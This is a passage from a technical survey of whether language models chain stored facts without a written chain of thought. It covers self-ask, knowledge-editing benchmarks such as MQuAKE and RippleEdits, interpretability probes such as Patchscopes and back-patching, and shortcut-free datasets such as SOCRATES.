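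GPT-3 answered 17.6% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it had to reply immediately. Press and colleagues raised this to 46.4% by using worked examples to elicit a chain of thought, and to 57.6% with their own method, self-ask. In self-ask, the examples show the model how to write a follow-up question, answer it, and continue until it can give the final answer. For example, when given the question of who was president of the United States when scientists discovered superconductivity, the model first writes a question about the date of the discovery, answers 1911, and then looks for the president in that year. Because the follow-up questions are written out, a program can also send them to a search engine and insert the results, which raised accuracy to 60.0%.

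Press and colleagues tested self-ask and ordinary chain of thought on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue without the accompanying paragraphs, and the two methods scored within about a point of each other. On Compositional Celebrities, self-ask narrowed the compositionality gap and in some cases closed it.

These gains show that GPT-3 had many of the necessary facts and could use them one at a time. They provide little evidence about latent composition, because a model that has written "1911" only has to answer a one-hop question about that year. The same applies to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation without that training. But o4-mini could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so its smaller gap can't be attributed to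 better chaining within a forward pass.

Bamboogle is now used mainly to test systems that search and write out their steps. One such system, described in *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), still got 29 of the 125 questions wrong, sometimes because its chain ended one hop too early.

### Changing one fact

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show whether the model derived it by combining two facts. Researchers can check this with knowledge editing. In the earlier example, the edit makes David Bowie the performer of "Imagine", and the answer should change to Iman if the model derives it.

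Researchers had developed editing methods to update models without retraining them, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) became the best known. It changes one feed-forward layer, treating the layer's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector Wk. For the edit "Burj Khalifa is located in Spain", ROME computes the key k\* that the words "Burj Khalifa" produce at that layer, and a value v\* that makes the model say "Spain". The new matrix is

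W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*, so the key now retrieves the new value. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits the disturbance to other facts. A related method, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers. Another, MEND, trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

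In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on chains of two to four facts from Wikidata. They kept only chains in which GPT-J, the 28-layer model from the recall experiments, could recall every fact, and had ChatGPT write three versions of each question. They then replaced one to four of the facts with false ones. In one example, the question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered. The true chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

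This part of the benchmark has 9,218 cases, of which the main experiments use 3,000. A model gets credit if it answers any of the three versions correctly. The results for GPT-J, in percent, come from a test set that Zhong and colleagues corrected in 2024:

| | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Chained question, direct answer | Chained question, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
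| Before editing | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

GPT-J could recall every fact involved, so the first row implies a gap of about 60%. After editing, the model usually recalled the new facts but hardly ever used them in a chain. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the editing methods hard-code a fact locally instead of integrating it into the model's knowledge.

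They found similar results with real-world changes. They compared Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and collected 1,868 cases such as Rishi Sunak succeeding Boris Johnson as prime minister, which changes the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" GPT-J learned all of these facts when edited with ROME or MEMIT, but its accuracy on the chained questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. After editing with MEND, accuracy was 16.0%, or 38.2% when the model wrote out its steps, so in that case the new facts were available but the model had trouble using them without writing out the steps.

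Their own solution, MeLLo, stores the edits as sentences instead of changing the model's weights. The model splits the question into parts. For each part, it gives an answer, looks up the most relevant edit and corrects the answer if the two conflict. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo reached 52.1% on the false facts and 91.1% on the real changes when each case was tested separately. This is a practical way to keep answers current, but the model again writes down every bridge entity.

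### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, looked at a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata and 2,000 false facts, 1,000 of them about popular subjects. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Two of the six kinds of test are two-hop questions. One asks for the profession of Prince's sibling, so the edit is the first hop. The other asks for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, so the edit is the second hop. The remaining tests check other logical consequences, such as Carminowe now having Prince as a sibling, or check that the edit also applies to "Prince Roger Nelson" and leaves other facts about Prince unchanged.

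Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. On GPT-2, ROME's success rate averaged 37.9% when the edited fact was the first hop and 37.7% when it was the second. MEMIT scored about the same, and MEND scored much lower, at 17.0% and 13.6%. At least 86.8% of the tests that used another name for the subject succeeded in every setting.

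If models stored two-hop answers ready-made, an edited model should mostly keep giving the old ones. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME for each of three models, and the old answer accounted for only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model gave another wrong answer or wrote something like "unknown". The sample mixes all kinds of test, so it doesn't settle whether models store two-hop answers, but it suggests that many edits disrupted the model's recall instead of leaving a memorised answer in place.

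Cohen and colleagues got their best results by leaving the weights unchanged and beginning the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On the recent facts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA then correctly answered 74.8% of the questions that used the new fact as the first hop, compared with 47.8% after editing with ROME. GPT-3 correctly answered between 83.3% and 100% of such first-hop questions, depending on the group of facts. Again, this method makes the question easier, because a prompt that names Prince's new sibling gives the bridge entity, and the model only has to supply that person's profession.

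### Failures of editing and failures of composition

An edit may fail to change a model's answers to multi-hop questions because the model doesn't chain facts, or because the editing method stored the new fact where the model can't use it in a chain. The MQuAKE results point to problems with the methods. When a model writes out the steps, it doesn't have to combine facts internally, yet GPT-J's accuracy with written steps fell by half, to 19.9%, after a ROME edit.

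He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, separated the two explanations by varying the layer that ROME edits. They used GPT-J and two-hop questions from MQuAKE, 240 with an edited first fact and 359 with an edited second fact, and asked for direct answers. For "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", the first-fact edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, and the second-fact edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

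| Layer edited | First fact edited: asked alone | First fact edited: two-hop question | Second fact edited: asked alone | Second fact edited: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

A new first fact works best when edited into an early layer, and a new second fact works best in a late one. The columns for the second fact show that the later the edit, the worse GPT-J recalled the fact by itself and the better it did on the chained question. This would be expected if the model looks up the two facts in sequence. The question never mentions the Burj Khalifa, so the key for it can only form after the model has worked out which building is meant, and by then layer 5 has already run. *CaKE* (2025), which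 proposes another editing method, gives the same explanation for why edits confined to particular layers fail in chains.

With the edit in layer 5, GPT-J correctly answered 28.3% of the questions whose first fact had been changed. That is not so far below the 40.5% it scored before any editing in Zhong and colleagues' tests, although their questions included longer chains and their scoring was more lenient. Much of the sharp drop in accuracy on MQuAKE may therefore come from the editing methods.

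He and colleagues also copied each new fact into six layers, which raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from edits to the second fact, where the new object, "Spain", is also the answer to the two-hop question. This makes it weak evidence of chaining, because a model that output "Spain" whenever the topic came up would also score well. The edited model showed signs of this. Its accuracy on the untouched first fact fell from 74.9% to 50.1%, and on a separate test its score for leaving similar subjects unchanged dropped from 76.3 to 17.0. MQuAKE as a whole has this weakness, since *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) finds 1,852 cases in the 3,000-question set where the object of an edited fact is also the final answer.

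Better editing methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that, after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5% of single-hop questions and 12.5% of multi-hop ones. A method that targets the components the model uses to chain facts raised both scores and cut the 49-point gap to about 25 points.

Some of this difficulty also appears in models that haven't been edited. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. The model learned the facts, but it couldn't use a fact as a second hop if it had seen that fact only by itself in training. Like an unsuccessful edit, ordinary training can leave a model able to recall a fact when asked but unable to reach it from another fact.

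### What researchers expected in 2023

The GPT-3 results gave little reason to expect that larger models would close the gap. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted in January 2023 that future language models would continue to struggle to compose facts without a chain of thought. Gao posted a question about this on the prediction market Manifold, titled *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, with a deadline of the start of 2026. The model had to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died.

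The rules exclude written intermediate steps, even "X + Y =" before the answer. They also exclude training or worked examples on similar combinations of facts, and allow Gao to substitute a similar question if a model seems to have learned this one. According to the discussion below the question, a model that is about 99% accurate on both the facts and the arithmetic should get about 98% of such combinations right, the product of the two. A score of 96% would be acceptable, but 70% would mean something was wrong. A model with GPT-3's gap of 40% would clearly fail by that standard.

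The sum isn't strictly a two-hop question, because the model can look up the two numbers independently before adding them. Gao's harder question does require a chain, because it asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to find the age and compute the sum before it can look up the element. Gao's prediction was wrong. Models released before the deadline could answer the sum, though only one of those tested could answer the harder question.

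## 2023–2024: The first searches for the bridge entity inside models

A wrong answer to a two-hop question doesn't show whether the model failed to find the bridge entity or found it and failed to use it. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried to find out which by studying the internal vectors of models with public weights. Some only read the vectors, and others changed them to see whether a wrong answer would become right.

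In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to detect reasoning steps from a model's attention. They gave Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA a list of facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed. They then used a simple classifier to try to reconstruct the proof from how strongly the model attended to each statement. The classifier's accuracy at identifying the relevant statements had nearly peaked by layer 2, but it could recover the order of the steps only from the middle layers. This suggests the model worked in stages. However, all the facts were in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can chain facts stored in its weights.

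### Testing each hop separately

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for internal chaining of facts in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. One of their prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 two-hop prompts, each paired with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The two-hop prompts fall into 52 types, the smallest with 31 prompts about the spouses of chief executives and the largest with 3,761 about the countries where game developers have their headquarters.

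For each hop, they made a change that should have a particular effect if the model chains the facts, and counted how often that effect occurred. They didn't count correct answers, because they expected several pathways to contribute to each one.

For the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls Stevie Wonder when it reads "the singer of 'Superstition'". They applied the logit lens to x(l), the vector at the last token of that phrase after layer l:

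recall(l) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x(l)) · W)["Stevie"]

LayerNorm rescales the vector, the matrix W gives each token its score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The score for a name uses only its first token. The researchers then compared this score with the one from an altered prompt that mentioned either "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The first hop counted as a success if the original prompt gave the higher score. The second comparison matters because the song title alone might make the model recall Stevie Wonder, whatever the relation.

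For the second hop, they measured how similarly the model completes the two-hop prompt and its one-hop partner:

consistency = −½ [H(p1, p2) + H(p2, p1)]

Here p1 and p2 are the model's probabilities for the next token after the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the two sets of probabilities disagree. Higher consistency means more similar answers. The measure works even when the model gets the name of Stevie Wonder's mother wrong, as long as it gives the same wrong name after both prompts.

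To connect the two measures, they moved the vector a little in the direction that raises recall fastest:

x′ = x + α∇recall(x)

They then calculated whether consistency started to rise as α increased from zero. If it did, a stronger memory of Stevie Wonder made the model's answer to the two-hop prompt more like its answer to a direct question about Wonder, and they counted the second hop as a success.

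The table gives the share of successes, in percent, at the layer where it was highest:

| | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 50 | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 50 | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 50 | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Chance is 50% because an irrelevant change should raise a score as often as it lowers it. As expected, a model with random weights scored about 50% on the second-hop test. The evidence for the first hop is fairly strong and grows with model size. The evidence for the second hop is moderate and doesn't grow with model size. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why the compositionality gap had not shrunk in larger GPT-3 models.

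In the 7B model, both hops succeeded together on 46% of prompts when the comparison was with another song, against 25% by chance. The hops had separate success rates of 71% and 64%, so both would succeed about 45% of the time even if they were independent. The joint result therefore adds little to the separate ones.

The averages cover question types with very different results. The paper's summary describes the pathway as used in more than 80% of prompts for some types, but 80% is the threshold for a single hop. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for both hops together at 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and 12 of the 52 types passed it in the 70B model. Questions about the national anthem of a country that the prompt identifies only indirectly had an especially high joint success rate, 82% in the 13B model. However, some types have only a few dozen prompts, and choosing the best layer for each type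 will have raised the scores somewhat.

### What the two scores leave open

In the 7B model, the 71% for the first hop comes from the very last layer, where the recall score is the probability that the next word is "Stevie". A high probability makes sense there, since English writers often follow a description with the name, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". But recall at the last layer can't contribute to the answer, because no later layer can carry the name to the end of the prompt. The 63% for the other comparison comes from layer 20 of 32, which is early enough for recall to contribute to the answer.

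The second-hop test counts a tiny increase in consistency as much as a large one, so 64% doesn't mean that the model answers 64% of the prompts by chaining facts. The test also artificially strengthens the model's recall of Stevie Wonder. It can show that later layers would respond to a stronger signal, but they may make little use of the normal signal.

There are also reasons why the method could miss real chaining. It examines one layer and one position at a time, while a model might spread the bridge entity over several. Yang and colleagues therefore consider their results a possible lower bound. They had also not screened their questions for shortcuts, a problem they took up in a follow-up, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

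### Following "Imagine" through the layers

Biran and colleagues studied where in the network each hop takes place. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. After screening out likely shortcuts by deleting words from the questions, they sampled 172 to 656 questions per model that the model answered correctly, and 202 to 595 that it got wrong although it answered each hop correctly on its own.

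"Hopping Too Late" (Biran et al., 2024) used Patchscopes, which has a model describe one of its own vectors in words. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it looked for the bridge entity, John Lennon, at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer, Yoko Ono, at the final word "is". It inserted the vector from each layer into every layer of a second run, in which the model produced the description, and sampled three descriptions each time. It counted a success if any of them named the right entity. By this generous standard, it found the bridge entity at the first position in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and the sample of questions, and the answer at the final position in 71 to 86% of the questions that the models got right.

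For the 32-layer LLaMA 2 7B, the averages over correctly answered questions suggest this sequence:

1. By about layer 9, the vector at "Imagine" carries enough information for the model to describe John Lennon.
2. Around layer 13, information moves from "Imagine" to "is". One of the tests for this was to stop "is" from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and see whether the answer changed.
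3. By about layer 16, the vector at "is" yields Yoko Ono.
4. Around layer 25, the network's updates at "is" start to favour the first token of the answer, with feed-forward layers contributing more often than attention.

This order led to the hypothesis behind the title *Hopping Too Late*, that the second hop may start too late to succeed. When a question names John Lennon and asks for his spouse, every layer can process his name. In the two-hop question, the model must first identify Lennon, and by then the layers that store the marriage may have already run. The model could therefore store both facts and still fail to combine them. He and colleagues later found that editing in a new second fact worked best in a late layer, which fits this account.

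If the hypothesis is right, the bridge entity should appear later when the model fails. The next table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for correct and then for failed questions:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at the title | Answer at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
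| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

The bridge entity appearing too late can explain only part of the failures. LLaMA 3 8B fits this explanation well, since the bridge entity appeared three layers later on the questions it failed than on those it answered correctly. But in LLaMA 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers, and in two models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on the questions they failed.

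Another result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Patchscopes found the right answer at the last word in 33 to 65% of failed questions. In those cases the model may have completed both hops and then output something else, which would mean it could retrieve the second fact. Alternatively, the layers after the insertion may have supplied the answer, a general weakness of Patchscopes.

The order of the hops may also be less consistent than the averages suggest. By the time the model reaches "Imagine", it has already read "the spouse of the performer of", so it could begin the second hop at the title. Biran and colleagues looked only for the bridge entity there. Longer chains may work differently. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found the expected order in two-hop questions, but as the number of hops increased, the final answer more often became readable before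 a bridge entity.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested their hypothesis more directly with back-patching. They ran a question once and saved a vector from a late layer, then ran the question again with that vector replacing the one at the same position in an earlier layer. For "Imagine", they could take the vector at "is" from layer 20 and insert it at layer 5. If the vector encodes Lennon and the request for a spouse, it can now pass through the layers that store whom he married.

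They tried this at both positions and counted a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer:

| Model | Failures repaired at the title | Failures repaired at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These percentages are impressive because back-patching adds no outside information. The saved vector comes entirely from the model's own processing of the question. The name John Lennon never appears in the prompt, and the experimenter doesn't need to know that he is the bridge entity.

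But the experimenter needs to know the answer to tell which combination of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations in which the source layer is later than the target, and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some may produce the right answer by accident. If each of 496 attempts had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for 39% of questions, about the rate for LLaMA 3 8B at the title. Real attempts aren't independent, since neighbouring layers contain similar vectors, so this isn't an estimate of how many repairs were accidental. It does show that the rates need a baseline, such as the success rate of equally many patches with unrelated vectors.

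The layers where back-patching worked are some evidence that its successes were not pure accident. At the last word of the question, back-patching in LLaMA 2 13B succeeded most often when vectors from upper layers were inserted into lower ones, as the hypothesis predicts. At the title, however, the best source layers were low ones, where the model was still working out the bridge entity. Back-patching there may have helped with the first hop, rather than with the problem of a second fact stored too early.

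Repairs at the last word could also have come from strengthening an answer that was already there, without any new look-up. The right answer was often readable at that position even in failed questions, so the vector saved there and inserted at an earlier layer may already have contained Yoko Ono. One could test this by comparing the repair rate for questions where the answer was readable beforehand with the rate for questions where it wasn't.

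Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a way to answer questions, because nobody can yet choose the right layers in advance. They expect a written chain of thought to work far better. Looped transformers build an idea similar to back-patching into the network.

### Supplying the bridge entity from outside

Other researchers tried to repair failures by giving the model the missing step. In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) converted the bridge entity's name into a vector and added it to the output of an attention layer in GPT-2. For "The God of Thunder is the son of", injecting "Thor" raised the probability of "Odin" from 0.84% to 3.37%.

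With the best injection layer and strength for each model and dataset, the average increase in the probability of the right answer ranged from 45% to 424%. The 424% increase was for the smaller version of GPT-2 on 1,000 automatically written prompts, where the right token's average probability started at 0.086% and so remained below half a percent. The model did no better on the matching one-hop prompts, at 0.07%, so it apparently didn't know most of these facts, and its failures are weak evidence about composition. The 45% increase, on 106 handwritten prompts with a starting probability of 8.7%, is more informative. On those prompts, injecting common but irrelevant words lowered the probability by 6 to 8%.

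Memory injection may work partly by making certain words more likely regardless of the question. In a later comparison on LLaMA-2-7B, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024, *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*) found that it raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 221%. But it also raised the probability of giving that same answer to unrelated questions by 2,672%, though from a very low level.

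Li and colleagues first looked at how models fail. In 200 examples from MQuAKE, LLaMA-2-7B's most common error, at 36%, was to stop at the bridge entity. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, it answered "France". In another 12%, it seemed to take a shortcut. For example, asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, it gave Italy instead of the expected answer, England. They also describe a failure that fits the "too late" hypothesis, in which the bridge entity became readable only in the last layer.

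Their repair method, CREME, uses a second question that names the bridge entity. Suppose the model wrongly gives France as the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. The experimenter also asks for the country of Edgar Allan Poe, who created Dupin, and records a middle attention layer's output at the end of that prompt. A weight edit of the same form as ROME then makes this layer produce the same output for the Dupin question. Editing raised the share of cases in which the right answer was more probable than the model's original wrong one from 59.5% to 87.5%. This measure is lenient, because 59.5% of cases met it before the edit even though the model had answered all of these questions wrongly.

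The effect on other questions is better evidence. After the edit about Poe's country, the model also changed its answer about where Dupin's creator died, from Paris to Baltimore. The edit must have made something about Poe available that the model could use to look up a different fact, because merely attaching "United States" to Dupin would not have changed this answer. On questions that shared only the first hop with the edited one, the probability of the right answer in LLaMA-2-7B rose by an average of 127%.

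### From a repair to a mechanism

These repairs suggest that a model can start looking up facts about Lennon from an internal vector that represents him, without reading the words "John Lennon". The one-hop tests had not shown this, because a model might have been able to recall those facts only when the name was in the prompt. The repairs do not establish that the models already had a mechanism for chaining facts that sometimes failed.

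But a complete mechanism also has to produce the vector for the bridge entity in time and deliver it to the right layers. In memory injection and CREME, the experimenter does this for the model by supplying either the bridge entity itself or what the model computes when the prompt names it. The model then faces something close to a one-hop question. In back-patching, the model does the first hop itself, but the experimenter copies the result from a later layer to an earlier one, which also gives the network extra layers of computation. When back-patching works, it shows that the model can carry out each hop, but the original computation has no such copying step.

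The repairs also concern questions that the models got wrong, so they can't show how a model reached its correct answers. Those might still have come from memorised associations that the screening missed. To find out, an experimenter has to do the opposite of a repair, removing the bridge entity and checking whether the answer gets worse.

Blocking attention from "is" to "Imagine", as Biran and colleagues did, would also disrupt a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono. Li and colleagues intervened more narrowly. They changed the vector at the last token of the question so that the logit lens no longer showed the bridge entity, while altering the scores of other words as little as possible. In layers 15 to 20, this lowered the probability of the right answer. Doing the same with randomly chosen words had almost no effect.

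This is the most direct evidence from these early studies that models use the bridge entity in an ordinary forward pass. However, the intervention can't lower the score for "Lennon" without changing other scores, because the vector in LLaMA-2-7B has only 4,096 entries while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The scores of words related to Lennon, including "Ono", are likely to fall most, and the comparison with random words doesn't rule this out. Replacing Lennon with another singer would be a better test, since lowering the score for "Ono" would not by itself make the model name the new singer's spouse.

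## 2024–2025: Removing shortcuts and teaching models fictional facts

To show that a model chains facts, researchers need questions it could not have answered any other way. In 2024, some kept real facts but discarded every question with a likely shortcut. Others invented people, trained a model on facts about them, and asked questions that combined two of those facts. The results seemed to conflict, and one group later withdrew its main conclusion.

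### Old answers after an edit

Whether a model can learn a shortcut depends partly on how often its training text mentions a chain's first and last entities together. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, counted such mentions for 3,000 MQuAKE questions. In Wikipedia, more than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once, and some more than 10,000 times. Twitter and the United States appear together so often that a model could guess the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive without knowing who that was. Donald Trump and the musician Jerry Rivers never appear together, so a model asked for the head of state of Rivers's country probably has to identify the country. Some counts look too high. The 25,834 for Fanta and Atlanta may include matches to words such as "fantasy".

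Ju and colleagues then looked for shortcuts inside GPT-J. They identified the feed-forward units that contributed most to each correct answer, and measured what share of the units behind the one-hop answers also contributed to the chained answer. For direct answers, the overlap was 3.4% when the two entities appeared together at most ten times and 2.9% when they appeared together more often. With a chain of thought, the overlap was 3.6% and 3.5%. These differences fit the idea that direct answers rely more on shortcuts, but they are too small to be strong evidence.

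The stronger evidence comes from editing facts in the models. In 15 to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method, the edited model recalled every new fact but still gave the old answer to at least one of three versions of the chained question. Ju and colleagues attribute these failures to shortcuts. In their example, an edit moves the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, but the model still names Asia as the host continent because it stored a direct link between the Games and Asia. The failures were more common for pairs that often appear together, which supports this explanation.

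However, a model can also reach the old answer by chaining. It may say "France" when asked for the host country but still represent Japan internally when the host country is only an intermediate step, which leads it to the old answer, Asia. Experiments from 2026, described below, found that fine-tuned models often do something like this, so shortcuts probably cause a smaller share of failures than Ju and colleagues estimated.

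They also tried removing the shortcuts by setting the units behind the old chained answers to zero for pairs that appeared together more than ten times. In LLaMA-2 7B, the share of cases with an old answer fell from 29–32% to 21–25%. But the share with at least one correct answer changed by less than three percentage points, and with one editing method it fell. When the old answer disappeared, another wrong answer usually replaced it.

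### Real facts that never appear together

In November 2024, Yang and colleagues followed up their LLaMA-2 tests by publishing SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a dataset designed to exclude shortcuts. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model could answer correctly just by associating her with the United States. The dataset's rules exclude such questions by requiring that the event took place outside the person's own country.

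Yang and colleagues chose pairs of facts from Wikidata in which each fact is likely to be well known but few texts would combine the two. They left out facts that change over time, such as who runs a company. They also removed questions where a name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the United States. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either model succeeded. Natalie Portman's name, for example, doesn't give away that she was born in Israel.

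This left about 100,000 questions. Yang and colleagues then wanted to remove those whose first and last entities had appeared together in a model's training text. Most developers don't publish that text, so the team instead searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections. They removed a question if any name for the first entity appeared in the same document as any name for the last, which left about 32,000. They then cut the number of questions about years, which greatly outnumbered the rest, and finished with 7,232.

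Yang and colleagues tested for guesses by deleting words from the question, as Biran and colleagues had done. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the actress Turid Balke was born. The answer is Albert Einstein, who won in 1921. But the model gave the same answer when the question left out Balke's name or the mention of a birth year, so this question did not count. The rule discards only questions the model answered correctly in full, so it can lower a model's score but never raise it. A model that did work out 1921 would also lose credit if Einstein was its default guess. They also discarded answers in which the model wrote the bridge entity first or listed several candidates.

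Their measure, latent composability, is the share of chained questions a model answers correctly among those for which it knows both facts. It is the opposite of the compositionality gap, calculated after these exclusions. They tested 41 models, and the two with the most correct answers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
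| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall score mostly reflects the questions about years, which make up 96% of the dataset. If the questions had been split evenly between countries and years, both models would have scored about 45%. The low overall score therefore means that these models rarely chain facts through a year, not that they rarely chain facts at all.

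With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8%, and models' scores varied much less between countries and years. The models therefore knew the facts about years and could combine them in writing. In 96% of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with a chain of thought, it had written the wrong bridge entity. Telling it to think step by step without writing anything down didn't help; it scored 6.1%.

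Larger models did slightly better on direct answers. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Yang and colleagues concluded that adding parameters alone would do little for latent composition. Later models have done much better on natural facts, however. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of a different set of two-hop questions, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*.

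### How much the shortcuts had mattered

To measure the effect of their precautions, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but no filters, and counted every correct answer. Scores were about three times as high. Shortcuts and guesses could account for roughly two-thirds of that higher score, though the unfiltered questions may also be about more famous people, and models recall facts about famous people more reliably.

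They also checked Compositional Celebrities, the dataset used to measure the 40% gap in GPT-3. Press and colleagues had chosen facts that seemed unlikely to appear together, but for 85% of the questions, both entities appeared together in at least one document of Dolma, a public training collection. For questions about the calling code of a celebrity's birthplace, such as Frida Kahlo's, the figure was 97%.

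The search overstates how many questions have a shortcut, because it looked only for matching text. A document that contains "Frida Kahlo" and the number 52 may have nothing to do with Mexico's calling code. Two of the three question types with a figure of 100% ask for a rounded latitude or longitude, which is also a short number. For the names of countries in Urdu, the figure was 21%. The search is still useful for building a strict test, because it removes every question with a possible shortcut.

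### Why countries and years differ

The high scores on country questions could mean that some shortcuts remained. Yang and colleagues therefore removed every country question whose first and last entities appeared together anywhere in Google Search, which covers about 400 billion documents. Only five models still had at least 30 usable questions, and their scores fell by an average of 3% of the original value. Documents missing from the first search therefore can't explain the high scores.

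A strong model might still guess some countries from names that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku could not place. But it would still have to make the second hop, from the guessed country to the answer, internally.

Yang and colleagues suggest that training text may combine facts about countries more often than facts about years. A model that often reads about the capitals, languages and leaders of people's home countries could learn to use countries as intermediate steps in general. They present this as speculation, based on studies in which fine-tuning on combined facts improved multi-hop answers.

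They also used Patchscopes to read the bridge entity from Mistral 7B's internal representation of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". This worked less often when the entity was a year than when it was a country, which suggests that the first hop often fails for years or leaves a weaker trace. The result doesn't explain why, and Patchscopes, which prompts a model to describe an entity, may work better for countries than for numbers.

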